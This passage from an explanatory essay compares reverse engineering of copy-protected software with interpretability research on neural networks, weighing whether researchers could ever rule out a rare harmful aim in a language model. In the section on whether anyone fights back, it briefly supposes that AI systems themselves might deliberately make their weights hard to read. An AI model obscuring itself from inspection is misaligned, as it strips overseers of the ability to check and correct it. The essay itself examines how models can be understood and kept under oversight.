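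It is often possible to change one behavior of a trained network. Amodei describes how Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The researchers didn't have to understand the rest of the model to do this, just as a cracker can disable a licence check without learning how the program sharpens photographs. Either change may have side effects.

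Explaining how a network does one task is harder, but researchers have done it for small networks and partly for larger ones. This kind of explanation is the closest counterpart to devirtualization, and the hopeful argument is most convincing here.

Safety may require much more than cracking does, because a cracker needs to find only one place where the protection fails. Olah says in his talk that he would most like to be able to state that a model will "never deliberately do X" in any situation, which he calls a distant ambition. To support such a statement, researchers would have to know that they had found every feature that could play a part, including any that becomes active only very rarely.

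According to Amodei, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, the researchers had found about 3% of them. AI Frontiers adds that short explanations tend to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

An analyst can sometimes rule out a behavior in ordinary software without reading all of it. For example, a program normally has to call the operating system to send data over the internet, so the analyst can concentrate on those calls. A harmful aim in a neural network has no separate channel to check, because good and bad advice both come out as text.

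Professional reverse engineers rarely attempt a full account anyway. Yona told Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, that trying to reverse-engineer everything is a massive waste of time. Nanda was surprised because he had assumed the goal was full decompilation. He has since given up on a complete account of AI models. The summary of his July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin suggested that seeing 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other safety methods. That could reveal a common harmful behavior but couldn't rule out one that appears in one conversation in a million.

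### Does anyone fight back?

Protector vendors respond to attacks. Irdeto issues updates, and Denuvo has gone to court. In June 2026, voices38 told a user that the company can fix vulnerabilities but "I will find new ones", according to PlayGround.ru's *voices38 о возможных улучшениях защиты Denuvo*.

A finished network doesn't change in response to the people studying it, so researchers can work on the same weights for as long as they like. This advantage could shrink if developers, or AI systems themselves, deliberately made weights hard to read.

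Researchers who have a network's weights can also study it more freely than neuroscientists can study a brain, a comparison Olah makes. The researchers know the strength of every connection, can record every unit without damaging anything, and can give colleagues an exact copy. They can repeat a run with the same input and change any number in the network to see what happens.

Crackers have many of the same freedoms, since they have a copy of the program and can rerun or alter it. But a protected program may check for a debugger, and altering one piece of VMProtect's bytecode garbles what follows. A network has no such defenses, and researchers can also calculate how a tiny change in any of its numbers would affect the output. That calculation is much less useful in a program made of yes-or-no steps.

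Being free to intervene on a network doesn't always give a clear answer. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads made the main name-copying heads look less important than they were. Outsiders have none of these freedoms with most commercial models, because the companies keep the weights secret.

### Does the work carry over to the next version?

Crackers gain a lot from reusing their work because much of a protector's design stays the same between builds. In September, Sobiraj said voices38's tools had become highly effective.

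Interpretability methods carry over to new models too, but the results often don't. A unit that responds to tennis in one model may have nothing to do with tennis in the next. Researchers who use circuit tracing have to train a new replacement model for each model they study and label its features again.

Some findings recur across networks. Olah reports that every image-recognition network his group examined had units that detect curves, and that language models with more than two layers develop attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. Nanda has suggested studying such structures in small networks first, then searching for signs of them in large ones. If most of a large model consisted of familiar structures, analysts would have less work to do on each new version, as crackers do.

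So far there is also evidence against this hope. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Finding a group of units involved in one task took months, and the units performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares add that each generation of models is much more complex than the last. A new version of a protector, by contrast, still has to protect much the same kinds of program.

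### What would a fair comparison hold equal?

A fair comparison would give both groups of analysts the same goal. The hours needed to disable a game's licence check can't sensibly be compared with the hours needed to show that a language model has no harmful aim. The two systems should also perform the same task, and someone should know the right answer to check their findings against.

The photo editor's licence rule, with its division by 17, would be a good test. Researchers could prepare three versions of it:

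- An ordinary program protected with VMProtect.
- A network whose weights a person or a language model has written to carry out the rule.
- A network trained on examples of valid and invalid licences.

Different analysts would have to work on recovering the rule from each version, because anyone who had solved one would know the answer to the others. They would need equal skill, time and information about what the system is for. Training the third version should be possible, since the network that added numbers on a circle solved a similar problem.

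Tools would be the hardest thing to equalize. A security researcher commenting on *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* on the forum LessWrong points out that modern reverse engineering depends on a few decades of tool-building. A disassembler may spend hours mapping a large program before an analyst begins. If the tools for networks are less mature, a slow result might be due more to the tools than to the difficulty of reading weights. The experimenters could partly correct for this by counting the hours each group spends building or adapting tools.

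The experiment would directly measure how much harder trained weights are to read than protected code, but only for one small rule. Nobody can yet run the same test on a large language model, because the test needs an ordinary program to protect that does what the model does, and nobody has written one.
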